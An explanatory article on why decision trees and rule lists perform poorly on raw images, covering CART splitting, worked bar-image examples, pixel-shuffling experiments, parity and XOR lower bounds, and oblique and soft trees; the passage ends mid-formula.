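# Why rule-based models fail on images and other unstructured inputs, and which interpretable models can replace them

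## What is a rule-based model, and what is an unstructured input?

A rule-based model is a machine-learning model that predicts by applying if-then tests to its input features, such as "if the blood pressure is low, then the risk is high." The main forms are decision trees, rule lists and rule sets. Researchers have built decision trees from data since the 1960s. Rule-based models appeal to doctors and courts because a person can follow every test that led to a prediction.

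That readability comes partly from the tests and partly from the features. Age and blood pressure mean something by themselves, but the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph usually doesn't, and rules over pixels tend to be both inaccurate and unreadable. Neural networks handle photographs far better, but nobody can follow how their millions of weights produce a prediction. So researchers who want readable image models mostly start with a neural network and constrain part of its calculation so that people can follow that part.

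### Trees, lists and sets

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart-attack patients and noted who survived more than 30 days. Leo Breiman and three colleagues used those records to build a test of three questions. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* lists them: the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours, the patient's age, and whether the patient has sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat). The tree below uses those questions, but its thresholds and patients are invented for illustration.

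```
Lowest systolic pressure 90 or below?
 ├─ yes: HIGH RISK
 └─ no:  Age over 60?
          ├─ no:  low risk
          └─ yes: Sinus tachycardia?
                   ├─ yes: HIGH RISK
                   └─ no:  low risk
```

| Patient | Lowest pressure | Age | Sinus tachycardia | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 50 | no | high risk |
| B | 120 | 55 | yes | low risk |
| C | 110 | 70 | yes | high risk |

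The tests on pressure and age are axis-aligned splits: each compares one feature with one threshold. (On a graph with one axis per feature, the dividing line stands at right angles to the axis of the tested feature.)

The same logic as a rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides:

- IF pressure is 90 or below, THEN high risk
- ELSE IF age is 60 or below, THEN low risk
- ELSE IF the patient has sinus tachycardia, THEN high risk
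- ELSE low risk

And as a rule set, in which the order doesn't matter:

- IF pressure is 90 or below, THEN high risk
- IF age is over 60 AND the patient has sinus tachycardia, THEN high risk
- If neither rule applies: low risk

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, define a rule as a conjunction of conditions paired with an outcome. A rule "fires" when all its conditions hold. A tree is a special rule set with one rule for each path from top to bottom, and exactly one of those rules fires for any patient. In other rule sets, several can fire together. Suppose someone adds "IF age is 60 or below, THEN low risk" to the set above. Patient A now triggers two rules with conflicting outcomes, and the model needs a way to choose between them. The rule list contains the same rule but avoids the conflict because the pressure rule comes first.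 But to understand a later rule in a list, a reader has to remember all the earlier ones.

A nurse can work through any of these models by hand by looking up at most three entries and making at most three comparisons. Such a model is usually called simulatable, which means that a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, 2026). Real rule lists can be just as short. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that the CORELS algorithm learned from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

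There is some direct evidence that the size of such models affects how well people learn and use them. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, taught 186 people to classify vehicles approaching a simulated checkpoint from three yes-or-no facts. One group learned a short tree that could stop after any question, another a complete tree that always went through all three, and the last a risk table. All three gave identical answers for every vehicle. Users of the short tree needed a median of 47 trials to master it, against 52.5 for the complete tree and 50.5 for the table, and made errors on 10.1% of trials, against 12.6% and 13.1%. The abstract calls all the effects large, but by the paper's own statistics, those for learning and errors were between small and medium-large. The gap was clearest in a surprise memory test, where 93.5% of the short tree's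 users reproduced its classifications perfectly, against 79.0% for the complete tree and 48.4% for the table.

*The power of simplicity* describes a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of chest-pain patients to the coronary care unit, though only about 25% needed it. A pocket calculator with a chart of about 50 probabilities sorted patients better, but the doctors disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Two researchers then replaced it with a tree of three questions.

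Even rule-based models are readable only up to a point, and larger ones are harder to read. Patient C's path through the tree contains three tests, but age and tachycardia alone determine the prediction, whatever the blood pressure. The unnecessary test is easy to spot among three. For long rule lists, finding a smallest sufficient reason for a prediction is NP-hard, which in practice makes it infeasible by hand. Siala and colleagues also found that well-known rule-learning software produces rule sets with conflicts and unnecessary conditions.

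### How software chooses the tests

The standard procedure, which Breiman's group published in 1984 as CART (Classification and Regression Trees), grows a tree from the top. At each point it tries every feature with every threshold that occurs in the data, so the heart-attack records offer at most 215 × 19 = 4,085 candidates for the first test. It scores each candidate by how far it separates the classes. The usual score starts from the Gini impurity of a group of cases,

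$$G = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the group that belongs to class $j$. The impurity is zero when all cases share one class. The gain from a split is the impurity before it minus the average impurity after it, weighted by the share of cases on each side:

$$\Delta = G - p_L G_L - p_R G_R.$$

The American Mathematical Society's article uses a classic table of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The impurity at the start is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 2/3. The test "petal length at most 2.45 cm" puts all 50 flowers of one species on one side (impurity 0) and an even mix of the other two on the other (impurity 1/2). The gain is 2/3 − (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3, which is half the starting impurity. After a second test, on petal width, the tree misclassifies only 4% of the flowers it learned from. CART keeps splitting until every group is pure, then prunes the tree by applying a fixed penalty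 for each leaf (end point).

This procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best test available at each step and never revises it. So when a tree performs badly, the cause may be the search rather than a limit of trees in general. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an artificial benchmark called Monk 2. CART's tree had 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.44%, while GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best possible balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with 9 leaves and an accuracy of 73.15%. At the time, such optimal methods were practical for thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features, but even a small grey image has hundreds of pixels.

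### Tabular data and unstructured inputs

Rudin and colleagues describe two extremes of data. In tabular data, each column is a feature with a meaning, such as age, sex or number of past strokes. Raw data, also called unstructured input, includes images, sound files and text, where each pixel, bit or word "is not useful on its own".

| Model family | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, rule lists, rule sets | Fairly clean tabular data, above all categories that interact in complex ways |
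| Scoring systems (add up a few whole-number points) | Fairly clean tabular data, where people need to memorise the model |
| Generalized additive models (add up one curve per feature) | Continuous features with at most pairwise interactions, such as large sets of medical records |
| Case-based reasoning (compare with known examples) | Any type, with different methods for each |
| Disentangled neural networks (separate internal units for separate properties) | Raw inputs: images, time series, text |

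Rule-based models appear only with tabular data. Two families of models remain for raw inputs, and both usually involve a neural network when applied to images.

Whether an input is unstructured depends as much on how it has been processed as on its subject. Medical records appear in the survey both as raw data and as material for additive models, which is reasonable because a doctor's free-text note is raw until someone extracts the blood pressure from it. Words also fit the definition less well than pixels do, since "excellent" in a film review carries a good deal of meaning by itself.

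An input can be easy to understand without being useful for prediction. The number on a hospital bed, for example, has a plain meaning but probably predicts nothing. Pixel rules can have the opposite problem. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that picked up the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the X-ray equipment and had nothing to do with the lungs. A rule that tested the brightness at that spot might predict fairly well, but someone reading it would not know why.

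### Why a short rule over pixels explains nothing

A sparse model uses few features or few rules. For tables, sparsity is usually part of what people mean by interpretability, and learning algorithms can aim for it directly. Rudin writes the goal as

$$\min_f \; \big(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ misclassifies}\big) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f).$$

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must cut the training error by at least one percentage point to be included. This penalty favors short models, which are useful because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A short model also makes it easier to catch a typing error or work out what would change if one input were different.

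None of this applies to photographs. A three-test tree for recognising dogs might begin "IF the red value at row 112, column 87 is above 140". Anyone could follow the tree in ten seconds without learning why the picture shows a dog. Rudin and colleagues argue that a model using only a few pixels of a natural image would not be interpretable. For natural images, the definition of interpretability therefore has to replace sparsity with some visual account of the model's intermediate steps.

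Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes simulatability, which concerns the model as a whole, from decomposability, which concerns its parts. Decomposability requires every input to be readily interpretable, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). The dog tree is easy to calculate, but the input used in its first test is not readily interpretable.

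A tree can be hard to interpret even when its features are meaningful. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two measurements, x and y, where the class depends only on which is larger. A person can state this rule in one sentence, but a tree of axis-aligned splits has to approximate the diagonal line y = x with a staircase, using a separate if-then rule for each step. A reader learns about as much from these rules as from a neural network's weights.

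### Inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two ways to make a prediction understandable. One is to build an inherently interpretable model, which its designers constrain so that people can follow how it reaches its predictions. The other is to train a black box, a model too complicated to follow, and then use a separate method to produce a post-hoc explanation of what it did. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction into a share for each feature. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered to the prediction.

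Rudin argues that such an account can't be completely faithful, meaning that it can't fully match the computation that produced the prediction. If a simple explanation model agreed with the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader doesn't know where. Even when the predictions agree, the reasons may differ. For example, an explanation model that uses race can mimic a model of re-arrest that uses only age and criminal history, because all of these are correlated. Rudin also shows saliency maps of one photograph for two different answers, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Such a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them.

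This argument is strong against simple stand-ins for a whole black box, but weaker against partial statements. For example, "these four features are enough to determine this prediction" can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands as a whole. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the milder claim that post-hoc methods can succeed on language models in principle, but that standard practice doesn't guarantee it because standard training doesn't prepare the model for them. That claim seems easier to defend.

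Inherent interpretability also comes in degrees. Rudin and colleagues call a model fully interpretable if people can understand its entire calculation, as they can with a sparse decision tree for a table of medical data. A model is partially interpretable if people can follow only some of the calculation, or can understand individual predictions but not the model as a whole. Rudin and colleagues prefer fully interpretable models for most tables. For photographs, the realistic candidates are only partially interpretable, and sources disagree on whether even these reduce accuracy. The survey says they do not, while *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) accepts a trade-off for images and text, though not necessarily for tables.

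### What a convolutional network computes

Most image models that compete with rule-based models, or borrow from them, contain a convolutional network. A computer stores a grey image as a grid of brightness values. The network's first layer has several filters, each a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The layer places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight over it, adds up the products and a constant, and typically replaces a negative result with zero. It then slides the filter across the image, repeating the calculation to produce a new grid with one number per position. If a filter has negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right, these numbers are high wherever a dark area has a bright area to its right. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to the grids from the layer before it.

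The resulting numbers are called learned features because training, not a person, sets the weights that produce them. Each feature depends on a region of the image called its receptive field. This region is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer of 3-by-3 filters and 5 by 5 after two, and it can cover the whole image in a deep network. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the learned features for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest sum. The layers before the final one, which turn the image into learned features, are called the encoder.

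Five public collections of images recur in the experiments on these models:

- MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels with the digit centred.
- Fashion-MNIST copies that format with ten kinds of clothing and is harder.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels.
- ImageNet, in its usual benchmark version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.
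- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for body parts and for attributes such as wing colour.

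## Why does a test on one pixel say so little?

A test on one pixel is weak mainly because we recognize a dog in a photograph by how the pixels compare with one another, and the test makes no such comparison. The dog can also stand anywhere in the frame, turn around or move into the shade, so the same pixel can have very different values in different photographs of it. Much of the evidence in an image is spread across hundreds of pixels that each shift the odds only a little. And a decision tree can't reuse in one branch what it learned in another, so it has to learn the same shape again everywhere it can appear.

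It helps to keep these causes apart, because a better search algorithm would cure some of the trouble and leave the rest untouched.

### A bar that can be anywhere

In a simple example, each image is a grid of 5 by 5 pixels that are either lit or dark. Every image contains one bar of three lit pixels, and the task is to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The edges wrap around, so a bar that runs off the bottom continues at the top of the same column.

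```
 vertical        horizontal
 . . . . .       . . . . .
 . # . . .       . . . . .
 . # . . .       . # # # .
 . # . . .       . . . . .
 . . . . .       . . . . .
```

A bar can start at any of the 25 pixels, so there are 25 vertical images and 25 horizontal ones. Now pick any pixel. Exactly three vertical bars cover it (with their top, middle or bottom pixel), and so do exactly three horizontal bars. The test "is this pixel lit?" therefore sends three images of each class one way and 22 of each class the other way. The Gini impurity is 1/2 before the split and 1/2 on both sides after it, so the gain is

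$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{6}{50}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{44}{50}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.$$

All 25 possible first tests have this score. Software that stops when no split helps would return a tree with no tests, which is right half the time, even though the problem has no noise and a small child could solve it.

Suppose the software picks a pixel anyway. Six images go to the branch where that pixel is lit. Among them, the pixel below is now quite informative, because it is lit in two of the three vertical images and none of the horizontal ones, for a gain of 1/4. But the other 44 images go to the other branch, which still has 22 vertical and 22 horizontal images, and the best test there has a gain of only 0.0125. The tree can now nearly separate the first six images but has made almost no progress on the other 44.

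Rules about pairs of pixels work better. "IF this pixel and the one below are lit, THEN vertical" never fires on a horizontal bar. Each vertical bar contains two such pairs, so the rule set doesn't need a rule for every pair. The pairs that start at rows 1, 3 and 5 of each column are enough to catch every vertical bar. Three rules for each of five columns make 15, and the answer is "horizontal" when none fires. This rule set is perfectly accurate, but it is the same idea written out 15 times, and the number of copies grows with the area of the image.

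A convolutional filter does the same task with three numbers: two weights of 1, one above the other, and a constant of −1. At each position, the filter adds the two pixel values, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero, so it outputs 1 if both pixels are lit and 0 otherwise. Adding these outputs over the whole image gives 2 for every vertical bar and 0 for every horizontal one.

| Image size | Pair rules | Numbers in the filter |
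|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 28 × 28 (the size of an MNIST digit) | 392 | 3 |
| 224 × 224 (a common size for photographs) | 25,088 | 3 |

If-then rules can still work on images when they test a quantity that already combines pixels. "IF the total is above zero, THEN vertical" is one such rule, and it is readable.

The filter also gives the right answer at positions where the training data had no bars. Suppose the training images include every horizontal bar but no vertical bar in the fifth column. Twelve pair rules now fit the data perfectly, and all five vertical bars in the fifth column fall through to the default answer, "horizontal". The filter gets all five right because its weights are the same in every column. (Rules written for horizontal bars, with "vertical" as the default, would also get them right, but only by luck.)

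Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, turned this difference into a theorem about networks. Their artificial images consist of k patches with d pixels each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, the rest contain noise, and the task is to tell the pattern from the negative. They compared three networks:

- In a convolutional network, all patches share one set of weights. It needs a number of training images that grows like k + d.
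- In a locally connected network, each patch has weights of its own. It needs at least on the order of kd images.
- In a fully connected network, every unit takes in all the pixels. It needs at least on the order of k²d images.

With 100 patches of 25 pixels, these expressions come to 125, 2,500 and 250,000. They leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. The fully connected network needs one factor of k because it has to learn where the patches are, and another because it has to learn the pattern separately in each patch.

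Sharing weights matters here because the pattern moves. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studied labels that depend on a few adjacent inputs and found that local connections alone were enough, with no benefit from sharing weights. Both results concern networks and don't directly cover trees. But a tree over pixels has neither local connections nor shared weights, and the 15 copied rules show the effect of lacking both in a very small image.

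### Light and rotation

Lighting changes pixel values. If a white shirt has a brightness of 180 and the wall behind it has a brightness of 120, the test "above 140" separates them. Halving the light lowers the values to 90 and 60, so both fail the test. The shirt is still one and a half times as bright as the wall, so a test that compares the two values would still separate them.

The bar images become an extreme case of this if each one also appears as a negative, with a dark bar on a lit background. Every pixel is then lit in exactly half the images of each class, so single-pixel tests are still worthless. The pair rules now fail too. In the negative of a horizontal bar, 19 of the 25 vertical pairs have both pixels lit, so the rules for those pairs fire when they shouldn't.

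One relation that does survive is whether a pixel differs from the one below it. This happens at two of the 25 positions in an image with a vertical bar (the ends of the bar) and at six with a horizontal bar. Turning the image into its negative changes neither number. Two sliding filters can count these differences, one for bright above dark and one for dark above bright. Such a difference is roughly what we call an edge, and many convolutional networks have filters of this kind in their early layers.

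Rotation is harder for convolutional networks too, because they share weights across positions but not across angles. A network usually needs several filters to cover the angles at which an edge can lie, but it can use the same filters across the whole image. If each of ten angles took as many pair rules as the vertical bars did, a rule-based model would need nearly 4,000 rules for a 28 by 28 image, while a convolutional network would need ten filters.

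### Shuffling the pixels

A tree learner ignores which pixels are next to each other. We can show this by rearranging the pixels of every training and test image in the same random way. The images then look like static to a person, but the learner still produces the same tree, with the pixels renamed.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) defines a general class of greedy tree algorithms, including CART, that score each test using only one feature's values and the labels. Shuffling may move the column of values for pixel 112 to position 730, but each value stays with the same label, so the column's score doesn't change. The software therefore picks the same column and splits the images the same way at every level of the tree, unless it breaks ties by position. An optimal search wouldn't change this,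 because every possible tree has a counterpart on the shuffled pixels that makes exactly the same errors.

For the bar images, this means that a tree gives a pixel and the one below it no special status among the 300 pairs of pixels.

A convolutional network does depend on the arrangement of pixels. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained one on ordinary images and on images whose pixels were all shuffled in the same way. He did the same with a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours either. The table gives their best accuracy on test images.

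| Images | Convolutional, ordinary | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, ordinary | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the shuffle lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, to slightly below that of the fully connected network, so nearly all of its advantage came from the arrangement of the pixels. Accuracy fell considerably even when Ivan cut the images into a four-by-four grid of squares and shuffled only the squares. When he moved pixels only within a limited distance, accuracy dropped quickly as the distance grew. A smaller network whose filters had gaps between their weights, so that each covered a wider area, reached 62% accuracy on the fully shuffled images, perhaps because it could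 detect some relations between pixels that the shuffle had moved far apart.

The drop on MNIST is small, and even 57.3% on CIFAR-10 is far better than the 10% expected from guessing. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way destroys shapes but preserves each pixel's relation to the label, and when digits are centred, single pixels still carry a good deal of information about the class. Ivan also found that the network made similar mistakes before and after shuffling. Ships and cars remained the easiest classes, and cats and dogs the hardest to tell apart.

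*Position* (2025), a paper on measures of how well networks generalize, includes a harsher version, which trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on 10,000 MNIST images. The test error was 1.4–2.5% on ordinary images, depending on the training method, and 4.1–6.0% when all images had the same shuffle. It rose to about 44–46% when every image had a different shuffle, which removes position and leaves only the number of pixels of each brightness. The network still got more than half of the digits right, which is a little surprising, though digits do differ in how much ink they use, with a 1 using less than an 8.

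### When no single pixel carries a signal

The rule "these two pixels differ" is called exclusive or (XOR) in logic. It is the simplest case in which two features together determine the answer but neither alone gives any information about it.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian worked out how this affects a greedy tree. Their data has d yes-or-no features, each set at random, and the label depends only on whether features 1 and 2 differ. A tree with four leaves solves the problem exactly, but greedy software has great trouble finding it, because each of these two features becomes informative only in a branch that has already tested the other. Until the software happens to test one of them, its choice of feature depends on chance patterns in the data.

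Accidents of this kind are rare when there are many features. A tree grown on n examples has roughly log₂ n tests on a typical path, because each test cuts the data approximately in half. So a path contains only a small, practically random sample of the features. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian prove that for any δ between 0 and 1,

$$n \le 2^{\delta(d-1)/2 \,-\, 2} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{expected squared error} \ge (1-\delta)\times\text{variance of the true signal}.$$

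If d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and δ = 0.1, the greedy tree's error would be at least 90% of the error of a model that always predicts the average, even with 137 billion training examples.

The problem here is the search, since they also prove that the number of examples the best-fitting tree needs grows only with the logarithm of d. If only two pixels are relevant, trying every pair would be practical, as there are only 306,936. But a shape usually takes more than two pixels, and there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five.

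It is less clear how much of this applies to images. The theorem assumes independent features that are on half the time, which its authors acknowledge is unlikely to describe any real dataset. In images, neighbouring pixels are strongly related, not independent. The bar images also break the assumption, and one blind split was enough to make other tests useful on them. In real images, most pixels are probably at least slightly related to the class.

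A slight relation can be enough. The same paper shows that greedy trees do well when the signal builds up in steps, with each new combination bringing in at most one feature that hasn't yet appeared. In $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, for example, the software can find $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, and then $x_3$ becomes informative within the branches. The software needs more data when the signal at a step is weak. If the first term is $\alpha x_1$ instead of $x_1$, the error stays large until the number of examples reaches the order of 1/α². For α = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 examples, far fewer than 137 billion.

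### Every leaf needs its own examples

*Decision Trees Do Not Generalize to New Variations* (Bengio, Delalleau and Simard, 2010) starts from the fact that a tree divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each leaf, and needs at least one training example in a region to make a sensible prediction there. So a tree can't have more useful leaves than training examples. If the correct answer varies over more regions than that, the tree will get some of them wrong, and better search can't fix this.

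Their cleanest case is parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the task is to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. For a tree of axis-aligned splits to have an error rate of at most ε, it needs at least

$$n \ge 2^d(1-2\varepsilon)$$

training examples. For 20 bits and an error of 10%, that is about 839,000 examples, or 80% of the 1,048,576 strings that exist.

The proof is short:

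1. Take a leaf whose path has tested fewer than d bits. At least one bit is still free, and flipping it turns an odd string into an even one. The strings in the leaf therefore form pairs with opposite answers, and the leaf's single prediction is wrong for exactly half of them.
2. A leaf can do better than this only if its path has tested all d bits, and then it contains just one string.
3. A tree with L leaves can thus have the right answer for certain on at most L of the $2^d$ strings, and it is wrong on half of the others. Its error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - L/2^d)$.
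4. Each leaf needs a training example, so L is at most n. Putting n in place of L and rearranging gives the bound.

A tree can therefore learn parity only by memorising most of the answers. The proof does not depend on how the software chose the tests, so the bound holds for the best possible tree as well as for a greedy one.

Yet parity is easy to compute. A person can read the string from left to right, keep track of "odd so far" or "even so far", and switch at every 1, which takes 20 steps for 20 bits. After ten bits, the person has only two cases to distinguish, while a tree that has tested the same ten bits has 1,024 branches. Each branch needs its own copy of everything that follows, learned from its own share of the examples. The 15 pair rules had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

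The argument also holds for continuous features if the labels alternate like the colours of a checkerboard. Dividing each of d features into k equal bands gives $k^d$ cells, with opposite labels in neighbouring cells. Each leaf of a tree is a box. Along any one feature, neighbouring bands cancel, so one colour exceeds the other by at most one band. Multiplying these surpluses across all the features gives a surplus of at most one cell in any box. A leaf's correct predictions can therefore cover at most one cell more than its errors, so a tree with error rate $\varepsilon$ needs at least $k^d(1-2\varepsilon)$ leaves. For an error rate of 10%, a chessboard's 64 squares require at least 52 leaves, and ten features with eight bands each require at least about 859 million.

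### How far the parity result goes

Parity is an unusual target because flipping any one bit reverses the right answer, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after one pixel changes. Images of the same class can also resemble one another pixel by pixel, so one leaf can cover many of them correctly. The figure of 839,000 is therefore not an estimate of how many examples a real image problem needs. But the counting argument still applies to images. If an object can appear in many positions, sizes and lighting conditions, and these variants fall into different leaves, then each leaf needs its own examples.

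Bengio and colleagues also state that their negative theorems don't cover sums of trees, which are widely used. A random forest, for example, trains many trees on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. Ten trees that each split once, on a different feature, have only 20 leaves in total, but together they divide the inputs into 1,024 regions. The prediction in each region is a sum of ten values, each learned from a large part of the training data, so it can be sensible even in a region with no training examples.

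That is a reason to expect more from forests, which get around the limit on the number of regions by adding up trees. But each tree is still grown by greedy search, so forests aren't good at parity either. Ten one-test trees would learn nothing from parity data, since no single bit is informative. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian extend their XOR theorem to forests of greedy trees. With labels of +1 and −1 and the same 137 billion examples, the error would still be at least 80% of the variance.

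Parity is also hard for neural networks. When the label is the parity of a small, unknown subset of bits, few examples are enough in principle, but finding the right bits takes an enormous amount of computation. The Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* illustrates the difficulty with a box that is supposed to tell a searcher "warmer" or "colder" but nearly always answers at random. Networks do have a proven advantage over greedy trees when the parity involves very few bits. For XOR, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian cite a proof that a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while greedy trees need exponentially many. This gap seems more relevant to images than parity on 20 bits does, because an edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels.

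### Many weak clues

Parity puts the whole signal into combinations of features. One might hope that trees do well in the opposite case, where each pixel contributes a little by itself and the contributions simply add up. Blue pixels in a photograph, for example, might each make "ship" slightly more likely than "truck". The true signal is then a sum with one term for each feature,

$$f(x) = \sum_j \phi_j(x_j),$$

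and no test is worthless at the start, so a greedy search always finds something to do. Trees are inefficient here as well, for a different reason.

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, studied trees that predict a number, with each leaf giving the average of its own training examples. If s features matter and their terms are smooth, the squared error can't fall faster than

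$$n^{-2/(s+2)}$$

as the number of examples n grows. This holds even if someone who already knows the true signal chooses all the tests.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. If a tree cuts each of the s features into m intervals, it has $m^s$ leaves. Each term varies over only 1/m of its range within a leaf, so the error from treating the leaf as flat shrinks like 1/m². But each leaf contains only about $n/m^s$ examples, so the error from noise grows like $m^s/n$. The total error is lowest around $m^{s+2} \approx n$, where both errors are about $n^{-2/(s+2)}$.

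A model that is itself a sum of curves doesn't have this problem, because it uses all the examples to estimate each curve. With enough data, its squared error can fall like $n^{-2/3}$, however many features matter. These rates imply the following cost of halving the error:

| Features that matter | Tree | Sum of curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 times as many examples | about 2.8 times |
| 20 | 2,048 times | about 2.8 times |
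| 100 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ times | about 2.8 times |

Tan, Agarwal and Yu attribute the problem to averaging within leaves, not to greedy search. If one pixel has the same small effect in every image, a tree that has already split on 19 other pixels must estimate that effect again in every branch, from the few images that reach it. An optimal search like GOSDT's would still produce leaves that average only their own examples.

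The theorem applies only to "honest" trees, which use one part of the data to choose the tests and another to compute the averages. To see whether the pattern holds more widely, the three researchers simulated data with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered equally, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The error of honest CART fell at almost exactly the predicted rate. Ordinary CART had a higher error that fell at a similar rate. With yes-or-no features, a tree can reach zero error with finitely many leaves, so they need a separate bound. The simulated curves had the shape that this bound predicts.

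Real images lie between parity and a pure sum, and their pixels are far from independent, so a tree may need fewer effective features than the pixel count suggests. The theorem also applies to predicting numbers, not classes. Still, it's hard to see how a readable tree could use several hundred pixels that each carry little information. A path with ten tests uses at most ten pixels, and a tree with longer paths soon runs out of training examples.

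Random forests did markedly better in these simulations, probably because different trees group the training examples differently and so pool more information. Their error still fell much more slowly than the best rate for additive signals. The researchers suggest sharing information between leaves, or combining a tree with an additive model, partly because a forest of several hundred trees lacks the readability that makes a single tree attractive.

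## What happens when trees are trained on raw images?

An ordinary decision tree trained on raw pixels classifies 86% of handwritten digits correctly but only 30% of small colour photographs. Trees that test weighted sums of pixels or the output of small convolutional filters are much more accurate on both. However, most of these tests are harder to read, and even the best of these trees does worse on photographs than a plain convolutional network.

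### Ordinary trees and forests

Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, trained several kinds of tree on the same four image datasets. Three of the methods were standard: CART, random forests, and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. They tuned each method's settings on the training images and measured its accuracy on 10,000 others. The last row of the table gives the record accuracies they cite for neural networks.

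| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Celeb-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree (CART) | 86.0% | 80.0% | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Random forest | 94.2% | 84.4% | 43.0% | 92.5% |
| XGBoost | 97.7% | 90.8% | 55.4% | 96.5% |
| Neural-network record | 99.9% | 96.9% | 99.5% | – |

Guessing would score 10% on the first three collections. On Celeb-A, the task was to tell men from women in photographs, so guessing would score 50%.

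Results on centred digits overstate how well trees classify images in general. A 1 usually has ink in the middle of the image and a 0 usually doesn't, so a test on one central pixel separates most 1s from 0s. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 have no such fixed position, so a single-pixel test mostly picks up the typical colour of a region, such as blue near the top.

The Celeb-A results suggest that an object's position in the frame matters more than whether the image is a photograph. These are colour photographs too, yet one tree classifies 85% of them correctly, partly because there are only two classes. The faces also seem to line up, because tests trained on these photographs put their largest weights on recognisable eyes, noses and mouths, which would be very unlikely if the faces were scattered around the frame.

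The records in the table come from elaborate networks, and the one that holds the CIFAR-10 record had already trained on other images. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (Erkek, Balci and Halay, 2026) reports results for a more ordinary network, with six convolutional layers, trained for ten passes through the data. Its accuracy peaked at 74.8%, which is 19 percentage points above XGBoost. That figure slightly overstates the network's accuracy because it is the best of ten readings on validation images, not a result on the test set. XGBoost came close to the 59.3% of Ivan's fully connected network, which also ignores which pixels are neighbours.

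### Weighted sums of pixels

An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b > 0.$$

An axis-aligned split is the special case with only one nonzero weight. With several nonzero weights, a single test can compare pixels. If the pixel on the white shirt has a weight of 1 and the pixel on the wall has a weight of −1, the weighted sum is positive in both full light and half light. A single test, x − y > 0, also replaces the staircase that an ordinary tree needs for the line y = x.

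The weights are hard to find. CART can try every pixel with every threshold, but it can't try every combination of 784 weights. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, avoids this search by changing all the weights in small steps that reduce the error. It doesn't work on an ordinary tree, because a tiny change in one weight usually leaves every image on the same side of the test. The error then stays the same, so there is no indication of which direction would reduce it.

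A soft tree removes this obstacle by sending each image down both branches. Node n gives the right branch a weight of

$$p_n(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_n \cdot x + b_n)}},$$

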